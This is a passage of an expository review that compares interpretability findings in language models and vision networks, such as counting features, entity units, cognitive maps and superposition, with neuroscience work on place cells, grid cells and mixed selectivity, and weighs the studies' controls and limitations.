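Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activations, so any independent check has to use models whose weights are public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) describes such an attempt with several families of models. It measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place, and how well a linear probe could read the character count at the best layer:

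| Model | Correct line breaks | Best R² | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (whole Gemma-3 family) | 0.49 | 18 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (whole GPT-2 family) | 0.36 | 6 |

The largest GPT-2 model gets about 20% of line breaks right, while the smaller Pythia-410m gets 64%, so size alone does not explain the differences. The researchers suspect that the training text matters more. The probe scores are also a poor guide to performance. The count is slightly easier to read from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m, even though Pythia-410m predicts line breaks far better.

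The main result holds in the models that do the task well. The averages for each count form a smooth curve, and individual features have hill-shaped tuning curves with peaks spread across the line. The layer where the count was easiest to read ranged from 3 to 18, with a median of 6, whereas in Haiku it was in the first two layers. Three dimensions usually captured at least 94% of the variance, while it took six to capture 95% in Haiku.

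Part of the disagreement could come from the test's design. T-Tech wrapped every passage at 150 characters, so the number of characters used nearly determines the number remaining. A feature that peaks at 62 characters could instead be responding to the 88 remaining. The experiment also included no ablations or substitutions, so it does not show that these models use the position information.

The project also compared tuning curves with automatic labels, which a language model writes after reading passages that activate a feature. The labels often sounded plausible but missed the feature's relationship to position. Gurnee and colleagues similarly saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to newlines, and could tell them apart only after plotting their responses to text of controlled widths. A reader of excerpts, human or machine, is unlikely to notice that a feature is active only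 around the fiftieth character.

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for the same geometry in other quantities, including the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of code, and the size of numbers. They report "place-cell" tiling for bracket depth in two Gemma models. But of the three tuning curves they show, one responds only at depth zero, one rises steadily with depth, and one peaks at the maximum. A typical place cell would not fire more and more towards one end of a track. In one of the models, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 also point in nearly the same direction, so there is little variation in direction across those depths to tile.

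The bracket result has another weakness. Bassi and Tomar say the geometry is simple because a token's identity reveals its depth, but depth depends on how many earlier brackets are still open. Their probes scored at least 99% on training data but only 53–57% on new data, which suggests that the probes learned which brackets happened to appear at which depths. For numbers, the features had no orderly tuning, although probes could partly decode the number's size.

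In one Gemma model, altering three directions in the activations lowered a probe's accuracy for indentation from 93% to 43%, while altering random directions had no effect. This shows where the information is, but the study measured only the probe's accuracy, not the text the model then wrote. The study derives no predictions from the term "place cell", which also doesn't describe the tuning curves very well.

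### One unit for each person or place

The extreme version of Barlow's neuron doctrine is the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to one's grandmother, however she appears, and to nobody else. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for its equivalent in seven language models. Their "entity cells" are individual units in the feed-forward parts of the network, unlike the count features.

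They chose 200 well-known people, places, films and other subjects. For each one, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every unit's activation at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as $z$, the number of standard deviations above the unit's average on unrelated prompts, and ranked the units by

$$S=\frac{(\text{mean of }z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of }z}$$

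Under this formula, units with strong, steady responses score higher. A unit with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with an average of 12 and a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the clearest results, the top-scoring unit was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the subjects.

But the score does not measure whether a unit responds to only one name, which is central to the idea of a grandmother cell. In the full list of units, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a top unit, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Japan and the Empire of Japan. Each pair ends in the same word, so the unit may be responding to that word. The last word cannot be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different units, and the unit for Paris stays the same when the name is written in other scripts. Most misspellings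 of Barack Obama's name also lead to the same unit.

The researchers then tested whether the units affect what the model can recall. When they multiplied the activation of Obama's unit by −3, a measure of the model's recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 subjects, 131 units passed this kind of test. Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the units are necessary for recall, but the test reverses a unit's output instead of just removing it. If the activation was 4, the unit now adds −12 times its output direction to the residual stream, which could disrupt recall even if the model would have recalled the facts without the unit.

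The opposite experiment is more impressive. The researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave the X token an activation averaged over many subjects. They then switched on one subject's unit. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, and counted a success if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens. The success rate was 63.3% with the right unit and 1.8% with either the wrong unit or none. However, they chose the activation strength separately for each subject, from values up to 200 times the usual departure from the average. They acknowledge that this may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

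"Grandmother cell" makes real predictions here. Suppressing the unit should impair recall of one subject and spare the others, and activating it should bring that subject's facts to mind. In Qwen2.5-7B, both often hold. They hold much less well elsewhere:

| Model | Units that passed the suppression test | Of these, units that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
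| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues describe the Obama unit as an access point to facts distributed across the network, rather than a store of everything the model can recall about him. This idea is more modest than the grandmother cell and fits the evidence better.

### Space units and cognitive maps

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could recover the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. They also reported individual "space neurons" whose activations track those coordinates. Place cells represent location too, but they track the animal's own position. A language model has no position of its own, so its space neurons track the locations of places mentioned in the text.

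The coordinates may also be a by-product of which words occur together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tested older word vectors, which assign each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. These vectors also carry information about latitude and longitude. For example, the names of places farther south tend to have vectors similar to those of "madagascar" and "dengue". Similarity to a single word correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45.

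*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how such patterns arise. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and the paper proves that this regularity arranges the months' vectors in a circle. Similar regularities explain why the coordinates of cities can be decoded. A map-like arrangement of place names is therefore weak evidence that a model navigates or reasons with a map. The character count needs a different explanation, because the model has to compute it anew for every line.

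In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol" and asked about relationships that the text did not state. Models with more than about ten billion parameters could usually answer, even when random strings of letters replaced the names.

To find out how the models store this information, the researchers combined activations from different prompts. In one experiment, they took the activations at the first "Beth" and replaced them with those at "Eve" from a prompt about another family with the same structure. The models then treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. Eve had kept her name but taken over Beth's place in the family. Further experiments suggest that the activation for a name $n$ in a role $s$ is roughly a sum:

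$$\mathbf{a}(n,s)\approx\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{name}}(n)+\boldsymbol{\phi}_{\text{role}}(s)$$

The researchers then compared two ways a model could store the roles. It could keep each stated relationship as a separate link and combine the links when a question needs them. Or it could work out each person's position in the family as it reads, by adding each new relationship to the last position, much as an animal does in path integration.

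To tell these apart, they used a second prompt that begins "Alice has mother Beth" and continues as before, which makes Carol Alice's sister. They moved the activations for its last part, from the second relationship to the name Carol, into the original prompt. If those activations contain Carol's position in the whole family, the models' answer should change to Alice's sister. If they contain only her link to Beth, the answer should still be Alice's granddaughter.

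The models mostly answered as if they had stored links. In some conditions, mainly with family trees, their answers shifted towards the other prediction and sometimes matched it closely. Qin and colleagues do not know why.

Transformers can form coordinates when a task requires them. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers to predict the next step of random walks that had to end at a fixed point on a square grid. After the attention stage, a linear probe could read the walker's position and the number of steps taken. Recurrent networks predicted the steps equally well without a separate stage of this kind, so the task does not determine how a network organises the information.

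Unlike "place cell" in the studies of counting, "cognitive map" led Qin and colleagues to an experiment that could have supported or contradicted the idea. The results mostly contradicted the version closest to path integration. They still support a looser sense of the term, in which a model represents the structure of a set of relationships separately from the names. This is a substantial finding, but it is as consistent with a list of links as with a map. In a final experiment, the researchers altered a few stored values so that the models still named Beth as Alice's daughter but gave Daisy as Beth's mother. No single family tree allows both answers, so the models must look up the two directions of a relationship at least partly separately.

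## Control experiments: place-like units in networks that do not navigate

Meeting the standard criteria for place cells is weak evidence that a neuron or unit is involved in navigation if many units also meet them in a system that does not need to track its location. This is hard to check in rats because every healthy rat navigates. It is much easier to check in an artificial network trained for another task, by giving it views of a room and applying the same criteria to its units.

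### Object recognition in a virtual room

Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, looked for place-like units in networks that recognise objects in photographs. They let a simulated animal move around a small square area of a virtual laboratory, with 289 possible locations in a 17 × 17 grid. At each location, it looked in 24 directions, 15° apart, which gave 6,936 images. The network processed each image separately, so it had no information about the animal's movements or its previous view.

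They tested two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image. They tested each network both after training on object recognition and with random weights.

They fitted a linear decoder to images from 30% of the locations and tested it on the rest. The decoder could use any of the networks, trained or not, to predict the animal's location, heading and distance from the nearest wall much better than guessing at random or always choosing the centre. Training improved VGG-16's scores, but the version with random weights also did well.

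This test is easier than it sounds because the decoder only had to interpolate. With 30% of locations chosen at random for training, a test location away from the walls had about a 6% chance (0.7⁸) of having no training location among its eight neighbours. Nearly all of these test locations were therefore next to a training location with similar views.

Luo and colleagues then classified the units with criteria from earlier studies:

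| Label | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Place | An active region of at least 10 pixels on the unit's activation map, but no more than half the floor |
| Head direction | Much stronger average activation when the animal faces some directions than others |
| Border | A border score above 0.5, which compares activation along one wall with activation in the centre |

Many units in VGG-16 met these criteria, in both early and late layers. Most of them met more than one, and a large share had both place and direction tuning. Some units in the untrained networks also met the criteria. The mix of types in a layer was not clearly related to how well the decoder could read location from that layer. Luo and colleagues conclude that "spatial cells" are inevitable in any sufficiently complex system, and that neuroscientists should stop searching for intuitive cell types.

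### How a cabinet detector becomes a place cell

Suppose a unit responds to a cabinet only when the cabinet fills about a third of the image, so the unit is inactive when the animal is too close or too far away. When the researchers average the unit's activation over all 24 directions, they find a patch of floor where it is active, and the unit counts as a place cell. It is also tuned to direction, because the animal sees the cabinet only when facing it. If many units work like this, that would explain why place and direction tuning so often occur together.

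Networks with random weights can also contain place-like units. Views from neighbouring locations are similar, and even an untrained network tends to turn similar images into similar activations. A unit's activation therefore varies smoothly across the floor. Any smooth map has peaks, and some of them will be the right size for a place field.

The border score is also easy to pass. In its usual form, it is

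$$\frac{b-c}{b+c}$$

where $b$ is the average activation within three bins of the most active wall and $c$ is the average in the centre. Take a unit whose input rises steadily from one wall of the 17 × 17 grid to the opposite one. If its activation rises in the same way from zero, it scores about 0.3. But units usually turn low values into zero. If this unit outputs zero up to the middle of the room and rises steadily from there, it scores about 0.7 and counts as a border cell, although nothing about it is specific to walls.

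### Removing the place-like units

To test whether these units matter, Luo and colleagues ranked them by how strongly they met each criterion, removed the top few per cent, and fitted a new decoder to the remaining units. They repeated this with larger cuts and compared the results with removing the same number of units at random. Even large cuts barely affected decoding, and removing the most place-like units did no more damage than removing random ones. Removing the units with the largest weights in the original decoder did more damage, but a new decoder could still recover some spatial information after large cuts.

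This is good evidence that information about location is redundant in these networks. It does not show that a navigating system could do without its place-like units, because the researchers fitted a new decoder after each cut. Suppose that $x$ is the animal's position along one wall, $h$ is some other variable, and three units output

$$A=x,\qquad B=x+h,\qquad C=h$$

$A$ is the obvious place-like unit. If we remove it, a new decoder can still calculate $x$ perfectly as $B-C$, but a system with fixed connections that steers by $A$ alone can no longer navigate. The information survives in both cases, and whether the system can still use it depends only on its wiring.

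In a conference version of the paper, Luo and colleagues call the procedure "lesioning", which makes it sound like damage to a working system. But they removed units only from the decoder's input, and the networks had no navigation task. A real test would require ablating units inside a network that navigates.

### The eLife reviews

The journal eLife published *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* with three reviews and an editors' assessment. The editors called the findings important but said the direct evidence for the conclusion was incomplete.

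The third reviewer made the most damaging objection, that a control undermines a finding only if the real data look no better than the control. Luo and colleagues did not make that comparison, and the reviewer listed several ways in which the units seem to differ from neurons. Few units in the network had place tuning without direction tuning, whereas such cells are common in the hippocampus. The network's head-direction units also depended heavily on location, while most head-direction cells in the brain hardly do. Its border units seemed to respond to a wall seen from one angle, while many real border cells respond whichever way the animal faces. The reviewer also thought the place criterion was looser than standard measures such as spatial information.

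The first reviewer pointed out that place cells and head-direction cells can keep working in the dark. A network that processes only images has no useful input in the dark. The reviewer also suspected that the distinctive edges on the walls of the virtual enclosure made location unusually easy to decode.

The second reviewer objected that training the decoder on location turned the object-recognition network into something like a navigation system. This objection is weaker, because the network's own weights stayed fixed and the researchers classified its units without using the decoder. The reviewer also noted that the study does not look for grid cells. This is a large gap in an argument about spatial cells in general, because it is much harder to get a hexagonal lattice of activity than a single patch from a view of a cabinet.

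In their reply, Luo and colleagues said they were offering a null hypothesis and a cautionary tale, not a model of the brain, and that their networks therefore did not need to reproduce every finding about spatial cells. They planned to blur the images to match a rodent's eyesight, try other environments and test for remapping. In December 2025, eLife still listed the paper as unrevised.

The reply is reasonable, but it supports a more modest claim than the one in the paper's title. The study shows that a rate map from one room is poor evidence for a dedicated spatial system, but neuroscientists have had better evidence since the 1970s. Some of the place cells that O'Keefe and Conway studied kept their fields as long as any two of four cues remained, which a cabinet detector could not do.

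### Neurons without a grid

The exclusion test's result may have a parallel in the entorhinal cortex, where many neurons have stable but irregularly arranged firing fields. Luo and colleagues cite recordings by Diehl and colleagues (2017) as evidence that spatial cells with neat labels may be no more important for working out location than neurons whose firing is hard to interpret. But Diehl and colleagues' title describes grid and non-grid cells as having "complementary coding schemes" for location and features of the environment, which would mean that neither group is superfluous.

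A review of the entorhinal cortex, *Coordinating Cognition*, likewise describes the irregular cells as adding to the spatial representation, alongside cells that respond to borders, speed or the direction of objects. In *Learning an Efficient Hippocampal Place Map from Entorhinal Inputs*, a model that learned a sparse code could form place cells from weakly spatial inputs alone, without grid cells. The model shows that cells in one region can respond clearly to location even if the cells that supply their input do not, though it does not show that the brain builds place cells this way.

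### Slowness and sparseness

Place-like units can also arise without navigation in networks that are not trained to recognize objects. In *Slowness and Sparseness Lead to Place, Head-Direction, and Spatial-View Cells*, Franzius, Sprekeler and Wiskott (2007) trained a network on video of what a virtual rat would see as it moved around a room. Each frame contained 38,400 numbers, although only three things changed as the rat moved: its two location coordinates and its head direction.

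The network's only goal in this stage was to find outputs that change slowly. It minimised

$$\Delta(y)=\left\langle \dot y^{\,2}\right\rangle$$

the average squared rate of change of an output $y$. Every output had to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, because otherwise the network could win by outputting a constant. The outputs also had to be uncorrelated, so that they did not all encode the same thing.

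Individual pixels change quickly as the rat moves, but its location changes gradually. Suppose one possible output rises and falls with location once a minute, and another rises and falls just as far with head direction every six seconds. The second changes ten times as fast, so its $\Delta$ is 100 times as large, and the network learns the first. The network cannot produce a slow output by averaging over time, because it has to calculate each output from a single frame.

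The slow outputs varied across the whole room in a somewhat grid-like pattern. A final stage recombined them into a sparse code, producing outputs with a single place field. A general rule for compressing natural input was enough to produce units that look designed for a purpose, as with Olshausen and Field's edge filters.

Franzius and colleagues could change the type of unit by changing how the rat moved:

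| Movement | What changes slowly | Resulting units |
|---|---|---|
| The head turns quickly compared with the body's movement through the room | Location | Place cells |
| The head turns slowly by comparison | Head direction | Head-direction cells |
| The animal keeps looking at one spot for a while as it moves | The spot it is looking at | Spatial-view cells, which researchers have found in primates |

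This makes the model more informative than a general claim that complex systems contain spatial cells, because it predicts which type should appear and when. However, the network has no memory, so it cannot perform path integration or explain firing in the dark, and Franzius and colleagues did not consider what an animal would use the cells for. They showed that place-like responses can arise without a goal of navigating, though evolution may still have put such responses to that use.

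### A microprocessor as a test animal

Researchers rarely know the right answer about a brain or a large network, so they can't easily tell when a method has misled them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied neuroscience's methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari games console. They used a simulation of all its 3,510 transistors and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as if they were an animal's behaviours.

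An earlier algorithm had sorted transistors into types by their wiring. Some of its groups corresponded to real functions, such as storing a state, inverting a signal or controlling the registers where the chip keeps numbers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups did not show how the chip reads and carries out an instruction.

The researchers then disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two binary digits, and a game may fail without one of these 385 because it happens to rely on an operation that the other games don't use. A neuroscientist who saw only that Donkey Kong failed might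 wrongly call the missing part a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The same problem affects tuning curves. Jonas and Kording analysed the tuning of individual transistors, counting each switch from off to on as a spike. A transistor in an adding circuit, for example, could appear tuned to screen brightness if bright scenes happened to require more additions. Across all their methods, many measurements looked surprisingly like those from brains but did not provide a meaningful understanding of the processor.

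One objection is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain. Brains are noisy and redundant and contain hundreds of types of neuron, whereas almost half of this chip's transistors are individually essential. Jonas and Kording acknowledge such differences but argue that many of them should make the chip easier to analyse. Their argument is only partly convincing, because a game's instructions are in a program outside the processor, and no study of the transistors alone could explain why Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall. A trained network's weights do contain what it has learned, so methods that look for units related to a behaviour have a better chance in a network than in this chip, although they can still make a general-purpose part look specialised.

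Jonas and Kording also suggest that lesions would have been easier to interpret if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation instead of running a whole game. This is an argument for studying narrow tasks, such as placing line breaks. One standard they mention for understanding a part is being able to describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. The hand-built curve detectors in InceptionV1 come fairly close to this for simple drawings.

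### Choosing a control

These studies call for four kinds of control, each of which tests a different explanation for a tidy response:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on an untrained network | The architecture and the input produce the response without any learning |
| Shuffle the data | The apparent link between response and location is chance |
| Analyse artificial maps made of smooth noise | Any response that varies smoothly would pass |
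| Test the same units in a new environment | The response depends on something particular to one room |

If a unit type is equally common before and after training, training did not produce it. The units could still be useful, since training can adjust later layers to use what the random weights provide. An untrained network is therefore a control for claims that a unit type is learned, but it can't show whether the trained network uses those units.

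Shuffling works well for noisy neurons but is often too lenient a test for artificial units. Randomly reassigning a unit's activations to locations produces a speckled map with no large fields. Almost any unit that responds smoothly to the view, including the cabinet detector, will look far more spatial than this shuffled map. Neuroscientists partly avoid this problem in moving animals by shifting the whole sequence of spikes in time, but Luo and colleagues used separate images, which have no such sequence to preserve.

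In a harder test, researchers generate random maps that are as smooth as the real ones, apply the same criteria, and count how many pass. If 30% of the random maps count as place cells, smoothness alone could explain place-like tuning in 30% of a network's units. The same baseline matters for claims about grid-like units in networks trained to navigate.

Real place cells may not clearly beat this baseline either, at least in how their fields are arranged. *Universal statistics of hippocampal place fields across species and dimensionalities* (2025) describes a model that takes a smooth random function and treats every region above a threshold as a place field. The model matched the arrangement and shapes of fields in bats and rodents, in small and large environments. This suggests that the connections into one part of the hippocampus are mostly random. The cells can still be useful for navigation,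 because a random set of fields can identify every location if it is stable and enough cells take part.

A new environment is the best test of whether "place cell" describes a unit better than "cabinet detector", but remapping alone is not enough evidence. *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* reports that a network with fixed random connections can reproduce remapping, as well as single fields in small spaces and multiple fields in large ones, provided that its activity is sparse and suitably normalised.

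Relationships between cells are harder to imitate. When an experimenter moves a prominent landmark and head-direction cells follow it, their preferred directions all rotate together, including those of cells that fire when the animal faces away from the landmark. In a collection of independent visual detectors, only the units that respond to the landmark would change. Researchers need to record many cells at once to detect this difference.

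## What recordings of whole populations add

When head-direction cells follow a landmark, their preferred directions rotate together. A single tuning curve can't show this, because seeing it requires comparing the responses of several cells. Some neuroscientists go further and argue that the single neuron is the wrong thing to examine. They think the brain computes with patterns of activity across many neurons, and that each neuron's own tuning may be an accident of how those patterns are divided among neurons.

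### Rotating two place units

Suppose that unit A has an activation of 1 at the west end of a track and 0 elsewhere, and that unit B does the same at the east end. Now replace them with two new units:

$$u=\frac{A+B}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{B-A}{\sqrt2}$$

| Location | A | B | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West end | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| East end | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

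A and B are perfect place units. Unit $u$ responds equally at both ends, and $v$ is positive at one end and negative at the other, so neither has a single place field.

A linear decoder works equally well with either pair. If its weights were $w_A$ and $w_B$ before, it gets exactly the same output by using $(w_A+w_B)/\sqrt2$ for $u$ and $(w_B-w_A)/\sqrt2$ for $v$. For example, weights of −1 and 1 distinguish east from west in the original pair, and weights of 0 and $\sqrt2$ do so in the new one. Replacing the original pair with $u$ and $v$ rotates the activation space by 45° and leaves the distance between any two patterns unchanged. The weights of a later layer that takes weighted sums could be adjusted in the same way, and the network would compute the same thing as before.

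Whittington and Dorrell call rotation a symmetry because it changes how individual neurons behave without changing the population's computation. Neuroscientists have many competing descriptions of neural codes (selective, mixed, sparse, modular and so on). Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026) argue in *GAC update* that some of the apparent contradictions arise because many coding properties depend on the choice of axes. Sparseness is an example. At either end of the track, only one of A and B is active, but both $u$ and $v$ are.

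### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal recordings that Hu and colleagues cite show that a population can carry information that its neurons' average responses do not. Two monkeys saw two objects in a row and had to remember the objects and their order. They then took one of two tests. In the recognition test, they compared the pair with a second sequence. In the recall test, they saw three objects and had to look at the two from the sequence in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tests made 24 conditions.

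The researchers kept all 237 neurons and removed the selectivity itself, rather than excluding the selective neurons, as Hu and colleagues suggest. For example, they removed selectivity for the type of test by adding noise until each neuron's average response was the same in recall as in recognition, while preserving the differences between individual conditions. A decoder could still identify the objects and the type of test better than chance, though it could identify the type of test only later in the trial, when the monkey had more to remember.

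This is possible because averaging across tests can hide how a neuron responds in each one. A neuron that fires for object A in recall and for object B in recognition has the same average response to both objects, but anyone who knows which test is running can tell the objects apart from its firing.

Neurons that respond to combinations also make some tasks possible for a simple readout. Suppose a downstream neuron adds up its weighted inputs and should fire for object A in recognition and object B in recall, but not for the other two combinations. Neuron O fires for object B, neuron T fires in recognition, and neuron M fires only when both conditions hold:

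| Condition | O | T | M | O + T − 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, recognition | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B, recall | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, recognition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With O and T alone, no weights work. The readout's totals for the top and bottom rows have the same sum as its totals for the two middle rows, so the middle two can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. M solves the problem because its response is not a weighted sum of O and T. Neuroscientists call this nonlinear mixed selectivity. A neuron that added O and T would have linear mixed selectivity and would not help, since the readout can already add them. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, researchers have found the linear kind only marginally in real recordings.

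There are $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, ways to sort 24 conditions into "fire" and "don't fire". The researchers estimated that a linear readout could learn all of them from responses like those they recorded, which means that the responses spanned the maximum of 24 dimensions. To reach that maximum, they had to add simulated neurons with the same statistics as the real ones. By contrast, simulated neurons that each encoded only one aspect of the task spanned fewer than eight dimensions, enough for a readout to learn at most a few hundred of the sortings.

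When the monkeys made mistakes in recall, their neurons' responses had fewer dimensions, and the loss came from the nonlinear part of the responses. A decoder could still identify the objects as accurately as on correct trials. One explanation is that the monkeys still had the right memory but in a form that later neurons could not use. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that the lost dimensions caused the mistakes.

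The researchers argue on theoretical grounds that nonlinear mixing also has a drawback, because it makes neurons more sensitive to variation that has nothing to do with the task. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity*, found nonlinear mixing more often in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex of macaques performing a working-memory task.

### More features than dimensions

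Superposition can also make a unit respond to several things. People often use the two terms for the same observation, but the reasons behind them are nearly opposite.

Take a network that has two dimensions in which to store three features. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, with the three directions 120° apart:

$$\mathbf d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad \mathbf d_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad \mathbf d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

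To read a feature, a later layer takes the inner product of the activation with that feature's direction and turns negative results into zero. When only feature 1 is present, the three inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the network recovers all three values from two numbers. When features 1 and 2 are both present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the first two are half what they should be. When all three are present, the directions cancel and every reading is 0.

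This arrangement works better the less often the features occur together. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any of them contains more than one. If each is present in half of inputs, more than half of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one, and the network would perform better if it dropped a feature.

The first dimension changes with all three features, so a researcher who plots its tuning will see a confusing mixture. No rotation can fix this, because two axes can't line up with three directions. The rotated place units look just as confusing, but they store only two features in two dimensions, so they involve no superposition. Mixed tuning is therefore weak evidence that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

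Nonlinear mixing in the prefrontal cortex spreads a few variables over many dimensions, and it is useful because neurons respond to combinations of those variables. Superposition instead represents many features in a few dimensions, and any effect that one feature has on the reading of another is an error. Different conditions also favour each. The monkeys always had to keep track of an object and a type of test together, whereas superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, such as cat faces and car bonnets.

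### A grid module on a torus

Recording a whole population helps in the prefrontal cortex because single neurons there are hard to interpret. Grid cells are among the easiest neurons to interpret, so they are a tougher test of whether population recordings add anything.

All the grid cells in a module share one lattice. When a rat walks one grid spacing along either of two lattice directions 60° apart, the module returns to the same pattern of activity. The possible patterns therefore form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, which loops back on itself in two directions. A rhombus of floor with a lattice point at each corner can be made into a torus by gluing two opposite edges together to form a tube and then joining the ends of the tube.

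This argument assumes that the lattices stay locked together from moment to moment, which researchers could not check with a dozen neurons at a time. Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, recorded between 546 and 2,571 neurons at once in three rats, using silicon probes with many recording sites. They identified six modules and analysed each one as follows:

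1. They counted every neuron's spikes in 10 ms bins, smoothed the counts and left out times when the rat was nearly still. With 149 grid cells, each moment becomes a list of 149 firing rates, or one point in a 149-dimensional space.
2. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the points vary most, and kept the top six.
3. To get a picture, they compressed the six dimensions to three with a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The cloud of points looked like a doughnut.
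4. To test this impression, they put a ball around every point in the six-dimensional version and gradually enlarged all the balls. As the balls merge, holes appear and later fill in. A torus should produce four features that last a long time: one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity.
5. They repeated the analysis 1,000 times after shifting each neuron's spikes in time by a random amount.

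All six modules had the four features, and each feature lasted longer than any in the shuffled data. The shape analysis itself does not use the rat's position.

The researchers next put the rats on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel. This distorted the hexagonal patterns in individual rate maps, but the population activity still formed a torus. Most neurons also fired at the same spot on the torus in both environments. Their maps on the torus had an average correlation of 0.79 between the two environments, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the neurons' identities. The population activity suggests that the grid was intact on the track and only its relationship to the floor had changed, even though a rate map alone would suggest that the grid had broken down.

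A rate map can't describe grid cell activity during sleep, because a sleeping rat isn't moving through space. In the population recordings, the torus persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. This is good evidence for an attractor network, in which connections between the neurons sustain the pattern. If grid cells simply inherited their firing from place cells, the relationships between grid cells should change during sleep, as those between place cells do. Gardner and colleagues accept that other inputs may also contribute, and their results don't show how the neurons are wired.

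*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports the same two-dimensional surface in mice that ran on a wheel with their heads fixed in place. The mice could only go forwards or backwards, so the torus can't simply be a copy of their path. But di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, found that rhythms in the neurons' firing play a key part in making the torus appear in the data, so its appearance may depend on more than the arrangement of the firing fields.

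The population analysis also relied on single neurons, because their individual behaviour guided the choice of which ones to pool. Gardner and colleagues first identified the grid cells by comparing the autocorrelograms of individual rate maps, and these cells made up only 8–26% of the neurons in each recording. In one module, all 111 grid cells together showed no torus during slow-wave sleep, but the 69 that tended to fire in bursts did.

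A torus doesn't explain the hexagons either. A module whose cells fired on a square lattice would also produce a torus, because its pattern would also repeat in two directions. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Principle of Isomorphism*, built a network whose activity had to lie on a torus and varied the size of the torus. Individual units had hexagonal rate maps only at intermediate sizes. The maps were diffuse on a small torus and closer to square on a large one. Xu and colleagues argue that the task of tracking position accounts for the torus, but they leave open what selects the hexagonal pattern. So rate maps and the overall shape of the population's activity each contain information about the code that the other lacks.

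### Do the axes matter?

If rotation made no difference, each brain and each trained network would have its own arbitrary axes. One individual's neurons would then match another's no better than random mixtures of them would. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this prediction in several brain systems and in convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. They found consistent axes across individuals, across networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input.

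The result in networks is interesting because the importance of faces and food to people might explain why human brains have neurons for them, but it wouldn't explain what happens in a convolutional network. Khosla and colleagues also report that the preferred axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons. But consistent axes aren't necessarily meaningful, since two networks could share a unit that responds to the same odd mixture of things.

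In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether axes affect performance. They trained 180 networks to sort small photographs into ten categories. At the same time, they trained some of the networks to match the axes of a reference network in one layer, and others to differ from them as much as possible. The networks that matched were more accurate whichever layer they chose, and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

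This is less conclusive than it looks, because the alignment measure depends on what the whole population represents as well as on what individual units do. A network forced to differ from the reference may therefore lose useful information as well as useful axes. Training networks to match a rotated copy of the reference would separate these two effects, since the copy contains the same information on different axes.

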